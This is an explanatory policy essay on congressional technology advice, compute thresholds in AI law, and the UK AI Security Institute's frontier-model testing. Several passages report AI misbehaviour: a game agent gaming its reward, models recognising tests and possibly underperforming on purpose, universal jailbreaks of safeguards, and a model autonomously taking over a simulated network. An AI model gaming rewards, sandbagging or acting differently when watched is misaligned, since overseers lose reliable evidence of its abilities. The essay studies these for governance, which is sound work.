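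The accusation of bias drew heavily on one dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a paper on it by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three analysts review it, and he refused the request after they advised him to stand by the paper.

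The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the programme, and said experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy. Yet in the same report Heritage praised OTA's independence and judged its quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. Carter's main judgement has held up, because the programme ended in 1993 without producing the shield Reagan had described. Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan asked for, but budget deficits and criticism from many other scientists also influenced those votes.

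Although OTA was right about missile defence, it did not win over the programme's supporters. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking its work on the subject in 1988, the same year the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. Democrats had controlled the House for as long as OTA had been operating, so some Republicans saw it as the other party's office even though its board was evenly split between the parties.

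The Federation of American Scientists, which wants OTA back, says low use by members did more than party politics to bring about its closure. This is plausible because an ordinary member could not order a study, and a committee chair who did might have moved on before it arrived. A few hundred members therefore had little to lose when OTA closed.

### What replaced it

Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, but soon used them about as much as before. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control, and GAO chose to examine biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002. GAO's technology assessment work continued on a small scale for years afterwards.

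In 2019 GAO set up a larger team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The team also audits federal science programmes, so only part of its time goes to explaining technology to Congress. Its position is not secure either. The House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's budget in June 2025, as CSRL's *OTA* page records, though the cut did not survive into the final law. (CSRL is the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns for OTA's return.)

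Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the research service and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser. Mark Takano, a California Democrat who has led most of the recent attempts to revive OTA, told a House subcommittee that Congress had strengthened the two agencies but had not created the office (Takano, 2024).

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, addressed both parts in two draft bills in July 2026. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's team permanent in law and give it $13.4 million a year for ten years. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser, who would hold monthly briefings and direct members' questions to the right office. The commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the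 bills.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate removed the money. Takano's accompanying bill had 51 co-sponsors, one of them a Republican. When he reintroduced it in the next two Congresses, it had 31 and then 11 co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to CSRL (2026). In May 2025, supporters again asked House appropriators for money in CSRL's *FY26 OTA Final Letter* (2025), but they were unsuccessful.

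Some on the right also support reviving OTA. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded in 2018 that this was the easiest way for Congress to learn about technology, even after considering the usual objections, including the fear that a new office would encourage more government intervention.

Takano tried again on October 29, 2026, this time with a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, among the bill's leaders. The bill would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). Its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. The office would have to coordinate with GAO and the research service to avoid the old charge that it duplicates their work. Takano says in Rep. Don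 Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that members would also get feedback on legislation.

The deadline is a sensible response to the complaint that OTA was slow and that few members used it. But two weeks is too short for the panels and reviews that made the old reports credible, so the office would still need time for longer studies. Scientists on leave from AI companies would bring current knowledge, but also a stake in how Congress regulates their employers. The bill doesn't specify funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's final budget after adjusting for inflation. Takano introduced the bill with about two months left in the Congress, so it had little chance of passing in 2026.

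### How Congress has tried to learn about AI

Since 2023 Congress has relied largely on temporary arrangements for advice on AI. That autumn Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums where senators heard from company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left committees to draft most of the legislation. The forums introduced many senators to the subject but created no permanent staff to advise committees on later bills.

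The House set up a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in February 2024, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It published a report with 89 recommendations that December and disbanded when the Congress ended. In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu introduced a bill that combines more than 20 proposals and acts on many of those recommendations, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). So the task force's work did lead to a bill, but nobody had the job of keeping the report up to date during the sixteen months in between, which is a long time in AI.

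TechCongress, a fellowship programme, places technologists with members of Congress and committees, typically for about a year. A fellow can read a draft bill the same afternoon it arrives, which OTA rarely could, but works for one office and usually takes the knowledge away when the placement ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls fellowships a good start and contrasts them with lobbyists for AI companies, who have been offering members draft bills. Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) similarly values OTA because it gave lawmakers a source of information other than the industry.

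### Advisers and laboratories

Suppose a committee is considering a bill that requires safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An office like OTA could explain what that threshold measures, estimate which companies it would cover, and compare it with other ways of choosing which models to test. It would need a testing laboratory to find out what a new model can do, but the laboratory's staff might not know what the committee's choices were or how to explain the results to members with little time to read them.

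OTA could judge polygraphs without a laboratory because other researchers had already published experiments on them. With a new frontier model, the developer may have the only test results. An adviser could use its legal powers to ask for those results, or pay an outside group to run new tests, but either way it would depend on someone else's measurements.

A country can have either kind of body without the other. The United States had OTA long before it had a laboratory for frontier models, and it now has such a laboratory, CAISI, but no OTA. Obernolte is trying to secure both through separate bills. He is co-leading the OTA revival and also sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, which the House science committee advanced in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

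CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and its leaders answer to the president. Congress therefore depends on executive branch experts to learn what a frontier model can do, much as it depended on them for information about space and weapons programmes in the 1960s. If Congress had its own advisers, they could read CAISI's results, ask what CAISI had not tested, and tell a committee when a reassuring score came from an easy test.

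## How gaps in knowledge enter legal texts: a 1992 copyright law and AI thresholds

A committee has to turn what it knows into legal definitions, and a definition can fail even when the advice behind it was sound. Before Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it had a study of home taping from its Office of Technology Assessment and a laboratory test of a copy-blocking device. Less than seven years later, a court ruled that the Act did not cover a new kind of music player that copied songs from computers.

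### A law written for digital tape

Digital audio tape can be copied repeatedly with almost no loss of quality, unlike ordinary cassettes, so record companies in the 1980s feared that one purchased album could supply thousands of listeners. In 1987 members of the House and Senate introduced bills that would have required every digital tape recorder to contain an anti-copying circuit designed by CBS Records. Record companies would cut a narrow band of frequencies out of their music, and the circuit would stop the recorder when it detected the gap.

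Congressional committees asked the National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology later in 1988, to find out whether a copy-prevention system for digital audio tape worked. *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems* (Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues, 1988) reported that it did not. On about half of the protected tracks studied, the recorder copied music it should have blocked. It also refused to record 16 of 502 unaltered tracks. Some listeners noticed the missing frequencies in some pieces, and the engineers found five ways around the system with circuits that cost about $100. Congress did not adopt the device, so in this case a public laboratory helped stop a bad requirement before it became law.

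Record companies, songwriters and electronics manufacturers then negotiated a compromise, which became the 1992 Act. The Act let consumers copy music for private use. Makers of digital audio recorders had to pay a royalty and install a different system, which allows any number of copies of an original but blocks copies of those copies. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a common household appliance, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

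The Act applied only to machines designed or marketed mainly for copying a "digital musical recording". Title 17 of the US Code defines this as an object, such as a compact disc, that holds "only sounds" and material incidental to them, and excludes any object that also holds computer programs. Computer makers had complained that an earlier draft could cover software that produces sound, and a Senate committee narrowed the wording. The committee hoped the new definition would save Congress from revisiting the subject almost every year.

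In 1998 the record industry sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. The industry lost its appeal in June 1999, in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), because of how the Act defined its terms. The Rio could copy music only from a computer's hard drive, and a hard drive did not count as a digital musical recording because it also holds word processors and other programs. The Act therefore did not cover a machine that could copy only from hard drives. It did not cover computers either, because copying music was not their primary purpose.

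A lower court had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since anyone could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose.

Congress knew in 1992 that computers could record music, but not that they would soon be a convenient way to do it. Storing one compact disc took hundreds of floppy disks, and downloading a single song took hours, until compression shrank the files to about a twelfth of their size. Even careful testing of tape recorders would not have revealed that this change was coming.

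*The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes the problem to Congress's overconfidence about a technology that few people had yet bought. That is part of the explanation, but Diamond told the court that the exemption for computers was a negotiated concession, without which the computer industry would have fought the bill. It supported this with a sworn statement from someone who took part in the talks. If Diamond was right, the record companies gave away something whose value they could not judge at the time. A broader definition would have made Diamond owe royalties, but it would not have made the Act's copying limits effective. MP3 files generally lacked the codes that the anti-copying system read, so the system would have done nothing in a Rio.

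### Proxies and misspecification

A proxy is a measurable feature that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour uses speed as a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 65 and others dangerously at 45, but a numerical limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. Almost every practical rule misclassifies some cases in this way.

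Misspecification occurs when the errors become so large that the proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to earn them by racing. Instead, the program drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course.

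If the purpose of the 1992 Act was to limit digital copies of copies, the Act was underinclusive, meaning that it missed cases its purpose covered. (O'Scannlain thought the main purpose was to protect personal copying, a purpose the Rio served well.) A rule can also be overinclusive, covering cases it was never meant for. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, and its definition of an autonomous vehicle technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one. An engineer could have found that mistake by reading the draft, because the cars were already on sale, but avoiding Congress's mistake in 1992 would have required predicting how people would listen to music in 1998.

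Other proxies work at first but become less useful over time. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No new limit could fix that, because the speed of a single machine no longer indicated how much computing power a foreign weapons laboratory could get. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

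### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Laws on frontier models have relied on a similar measure, the compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, ten times as many.

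Anyone who knows two facts about a conventional language model can estimate its training compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to improve the prediction, for a total of about six.

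Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The other two models in the table come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. All three are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
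|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A regulator who put the total into the formula would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the EU's threshold.

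DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of its tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. GLM-5 is much more capable than Llama 3.1, especially at writing software, and took less than a fifth of the compute. So only Llama 3.1, the weakest of the three, is above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

There is still a good case for compute thresholds. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that developers can estimate compute before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. They accept that compute is not a precise measure of danger, and would use it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, filing a report is a small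 burden on the developer, but having to stop work and apply for a licence would be a much larger one. Whichever duty applies, the filter misses any dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

### What the formula leaves out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Computing power used at that stage, called inference-time compute, can improve a trained model's results without increasing the number of training operations.

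*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this badly weakens compute thresholds. People disagree about whether o1 would have crossed the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly would not have, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately does not account for their combined abilities.

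Distillation is another way to get more ability from less training. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens written by a 400-billion-parameter model. By the formula, training the small model took 6 × 10²² operations. Writing the text, at two operations per parameter for each token, took about 8 × 10²³, or 13 times as many. A statute has to specify whether the operations used to write the text count toward the small model's total, and whether any of those used to train the large model do.

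Developers also do more training after a model has learned to predict text. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, these later stages once took about 1% of the training budget, but by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%. The simple formula does not capture this well, because in much of this later training the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, and the attempts also take computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a drafter would have to answer, such as whether a company should count a training run that failed halfway and had to restart, and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Each US state could answer differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

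Over time, a fixed threshold will also include too many models, as computing power gets cheaper and more companies can afford enough of it to cross the threshold. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that compute differs from the measures used in banking law, which sets stricter rules for larger banks. Banks usually want to grow, whereas AI developers already want to spend less on computing, and a threshold gives them another reason to.

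### SB 1047's $100 million condition

California's legislature tried to deal with falling prices by adding a second condition. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have covered a newly trained model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For a model made by further training a covered model, the thresholds would have been 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

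Winter and Bullock use the $100 million figure to show the danger of fixing numbers in a statute. They say it became more or less obsolete within months because DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1, its reasoning model.

DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It also leaves out the additional training that turned the base model, V3, into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000. Repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would therefore cost far more than $6 million. But SB 1047 also counted only the price of the computing used in training, so the comparison with its $100 million condition is fair.

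The bill would also not have covered V3 because the model was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the compute threshold. At DeepSeek's prices, the cost condition would have made no difference at first, because 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $170 million. But once prices fell by about two-fifths, a developer could have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and escaped the law. As computing became cheaper still, the condition would have raised the effective compute threshold, protecting small companies but exempting steadily larger models.

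From 2027 a state agency could have updated the two compute thresholds, subject to approval by a new board, but not the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation. If the agency had decided that models like V3 were dangerous, it could have lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10²⁴, but the $100 million condition would still have excluded them. Winter and Bullock are right that only a new statute could have covered such models here.

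The legislature knew that it was limiting the agency's discretion. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill, presented the fixed amount as a reassurance to critics because only the legislature could change it. Like the computer exemption in 1992, the fixed amount was partly a political bargain. With better technical advice, legislators would have known what they were giving up, but they might still have made the deal.

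### Remedies that do not need a testing agency

Drafters can add a purpose clause, which states what a rule is for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends one for compute thresholds that are likely to end up in court, though it acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. It says that a clause telling judges to interpret the whole law in line with its purpose binds even judges who prefer the literal text. Purpose clauses help most with vague words such as "vehicle", which a judge can read broadly or narrowly. They cannot let a judge read 3.3 × 10²⁴ as more than 10²⁶. They also leave companies with less certainty, because companies have to guess how a court will apply the purpose to them.

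An expiry date makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it, so legislators have to revisit outdated definitions. But a useful law can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, expired on October 1, 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress temporarily revived it six weeks later. A required review carries less risk because the law stays in force while officials assess it. However, *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that US agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

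Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. It would also cover a large developer's small models and risks that do not come from any particular model, such as a spy on the staff or poor protection of a valuable training method. Legislators without technical training can follow company spending more easily than changes in training methods, and the figure should need updating less often.

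But spending is also only a proxy for risk. A spending threshold would exempt a small company with one dangerous model and impose duties on a large company even if its models were harmless. Companies might also move research into separate firms to stay below the threshold, so a statute would have to treat related firms as one. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, for example by using a model's training compute to decide which companies are covered and then regulating all of those companies' risky activities.

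### Remedies that need one

A capability trigger applies a law to models based on the dangerous things they can do. For example, a law might cover any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, however little it cost to train. This avoids the main weakness of compute and cost thresholds, but someone has to determine what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if developers do the testing, a trigger gives them a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to report them. A public agency with access to the models could reduce this problem by running the tests itself. It would still face another problem they raise, that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

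The if-then rules that Winter and Bullock favour work only if someone can tell that the triggering event has happened. Some events are easy to observe, such as a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, but a rule triggered by one takes effect only after the damage is done. An earlier warning usually has to come from a test. For example, stricter security duties might begin when a model breaks into 30 of 50 practice machines. The agency would have to keep the machines secret so that nobody can train a model to pass or fail, replace them as real networks change, and check whether a model is performing below its true ability. If the agency lacks staff who can do this, a legislature that replaces a compute threshold with a test is still relying on a poor proxy.

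If legislators let an agency define "frontier model", the agency can raise or lower a compute threshold without running any tests. But it needs tests to discover that small models have become dangerous, or that compute is no longer a useful measure. US officials revised the supercomputer limit six times and were still using the wrong measure at the end.

Even an agency that is willing to update its rules may be slow to do so. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits and sold the new versions there. The department did not close the gap until October 2023, a year later, though it then used an emergency procedure to put the new rule into effect within a week. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of the redesigned chips, the H800.

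Delegation is also politically difficult, because companies worry about what an agency might do with a definition it can change. Legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation from SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI bill, in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

### Delegation after *Loper Bright*

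*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to federal agencies on unclear statutes, was about whether herring boats had to pay for the government observers they carried. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, used a future AI law as an example. She said Congress could hardly see a week ahead on AI and would have to leave gaps in the law.

Suppose a federal statute requires tests of "frontier models" without defining the term, and an agency decides that it includes a small model that becomes dangerous when given an hour to work on a problem. If the developer sues, the agency now has to persuade a judge that this is the best reading of the statute. The judge may give some weight to the agency's technical experience but does not have to accept its view.

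Congress can avoid much of this by telling the agency to define "frontier model" by regulation and listing what it must consider, such as test results, training compute and number of users. The judge would then check whether the agency had stayed within its power and reasoned properly, instead of choosing the definition. Congress may also have to state how far that power extends, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise an agency to decide questions of vast economic or political importance.

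The Court left in place deference to agencies on questions of fact. A judge may give little weight to an agency's opinion about what "frontier" means but still accept its finding that a particular model can break into a power company's network, if the evidence supports it. An agency that has tested the model itself can supply that evidence without relying on the developer.

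## The United Kingdom: an evaluation institute without a general AI statute

The British government has tested frontier models since 2023, but Parliament has passed no statute on them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which does the testing, relies on companies to hand over their models before release and cannot demand a model or block a launch. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, defended this approach in October 2023 by asking how Britain could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

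### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started work in June, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, hired from AI companies and universities. In November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute.

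By the spring of 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it also announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests and whose researchers it tries to hire. By 2025 the technical team had more than 100 people, and the institute's budget was about £66 million a year.

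In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ministers also cite £500 million in the same Budget, but that covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing. Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

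Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many people from AI companies, so AISI pays more. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, more than half the money was an allowance for scarce technical skills, on top of a normal government salary. This is still less than the private sector pays, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. One attraction is the work itself, since AISI researchers may test unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, which researchers at OpenAI do not get to do.

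AISI also has access to Britain's public research supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced chips. AISI needs less computing power than a developer because it does not train frontier models, and companies usually run their own closed models while AISI sends in the tests. It still needs its own machines to experiment on open-weight models and research new methods.

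The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on February 14, 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The tests changed less than the new name suggests. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) still lists autonomous behaviour and AI's influence on people among the areas AISI examines, alongside cyber security, biology, chemistry and safeguards.

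AISI remains part of a government department, so it answers to ministers and has no legal independence from them. Its leadership has also changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, who was director at the end of 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he had joined only a few months earlier. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director.

### How a government evaluation works

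Testers begin an evaluation by negotiating access with the model's developer. They need to know whether they will get the final model or an earlier version, how many days they will have, and who may see the results. To test capability, they may also ask the developer to switch off the model's refusals. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model that didn't write an attack program was unable to or refused.

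The testers then choose which risks to examine, since a few weeks is not long enough for everything. A government has an advantage over the developer here, because its intelligence and defence staff know things about weapons and attempted attacks that they cannot share with a company. They can tell the testers which steps real attackers find difficult.

Next, the testers turn a general fear into tasks they can score. To test whether a model could help criminals break into a company, for example, they might build a practice network and divide the break-in into steps. They also keep the solutions private so that models aren't trained on them. AISI built software called Inspect to run such tests and record the results, and released it for free. Several other national institutes now use it, including the American one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

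Testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. The same model can do badly with one set of instructions and well with another. It may also need software tools, more time to work through a problem, or several attempts. Criminals who obtain the model will have months to find out what works, so a tester who tries only once will underestimate the danger.

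Testers also need something to compare a score with. They can ask human professionals to do the same tasks, estimate how long the tasks would take a person, or run older models through the same test. Comparison with older models costs little and shows how fast abilities are changing. Comparison with people is a better guide to whether an ability matters, because a model that can do twenty hours of a professional's work on an attack saves real effort for a criminal without professional skills.

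Scoring is simple when the goal is a hidden password, which the model either finds or does not. To score a long answer about laboratory work, AISI needs experts or a carefully checked automatic marker. Testers should also read the records of individual attempts, since a model can fail because a practice machine broke, or succeed through a shortcut that would not exist in a real network.

The testers report their findings to the developer, who may be able to fix a weakness before release, and to ministers and security officials. They may publish the findings afterwards, but do not have to. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years but shared the results mainly within government and with companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. There are good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the limited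 disclosure meant that members of Parliament could not judge what AISI had learned or whether ministers were acting on it.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and said its hacking abilities made it too dangerous for general release. Some people suspected that this claim was marketing. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier models it had tested in similar ways since 2023. AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

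The first set of tests used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical people with no security training to tasks for experts. At the two harder levels, each model got an average of five runs and could use up to 50 million tokens, counting what it read and wrote. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

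Each challenge tests one skill, while a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Across all ten attempts it finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

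The average number of steps is more informative than the number of full successes because it also reflects the seven unfinished attacks. With only ten attempts, three full successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before this equipment, so AISI warned against concluding from its failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. But no model had completed "Cooling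 Tower" before, and a minister relying on the April results would have had outdated information by mid-May.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from the April tests that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The practice networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation. AISI planned further tests on harder networks with active defences. The April results were still useful to the public because they supported Anthropic's claim of a real advance, but not the most alarming versions of that claim.

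### Two years of trends

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a summary of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of cyber task that models could finish without help, measured by how long a person would take, was doubling roughly every eight months. Models had also overtaken researchers with doctorates on some tests of biology and chemistry knowledge.

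Some of the trends were reassuring. A "universal jailbreak" is a general method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. For two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. But they still found one, and *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement, reports that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to bypass would stop a casual user but not a well-organised group, and anyone who found a method could pass it on.

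The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if AISI discovers a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, the government may have about half a year before people can download a model with a similar ability. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards.

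### What test results cannot settle

A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. Suppose a model has a one-in-twenty chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. A tester who stops after ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who makes a hundred attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one. More computing power can also change the result. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

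Models can also notice that someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the research group Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in one exchange the model said that it thought it was being tested and would prefer the testers to be honest about it. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behavior is little evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. It could also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and check a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

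A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for reassuring results, such as its failure to complete an attack or its obedience to instructions. Governments that want to know whether a model is safe depend heavily on these results. Awareness matters less when a model demonstrates a capability. When Mythos Preview took over a practice network, it showed that it could do so, whether or not it knew the network was a simulation.

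Safeguards can also change after the test. A company may adjust its filters every week, give trusted customers a version with fewer restrictions, or connect the model to new tools. AISI's findings apply only to the version and conditions it examined. If the company has no duty to report changes, AISI may not know that its findings no longer apply.

Finally, a score doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. A model that solves 73% of expert hacking tasks can help a hospital find its weaknesses or help a criminal exploit them. Whether to release it depends on who would get it, how well hospitals are defended, and how much danger the public should bear for the benefits. AISI can inform that judgement but has no authority to make it. Britain has no statute that gives the decision to a regulator or sets a limit in advance, so the developer decides.

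### The bill that has not arrived

Sunak's government wanted existing regulators to handle AI under their existing powers. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation on those companies, but the accompanying list of bills included no such bill.

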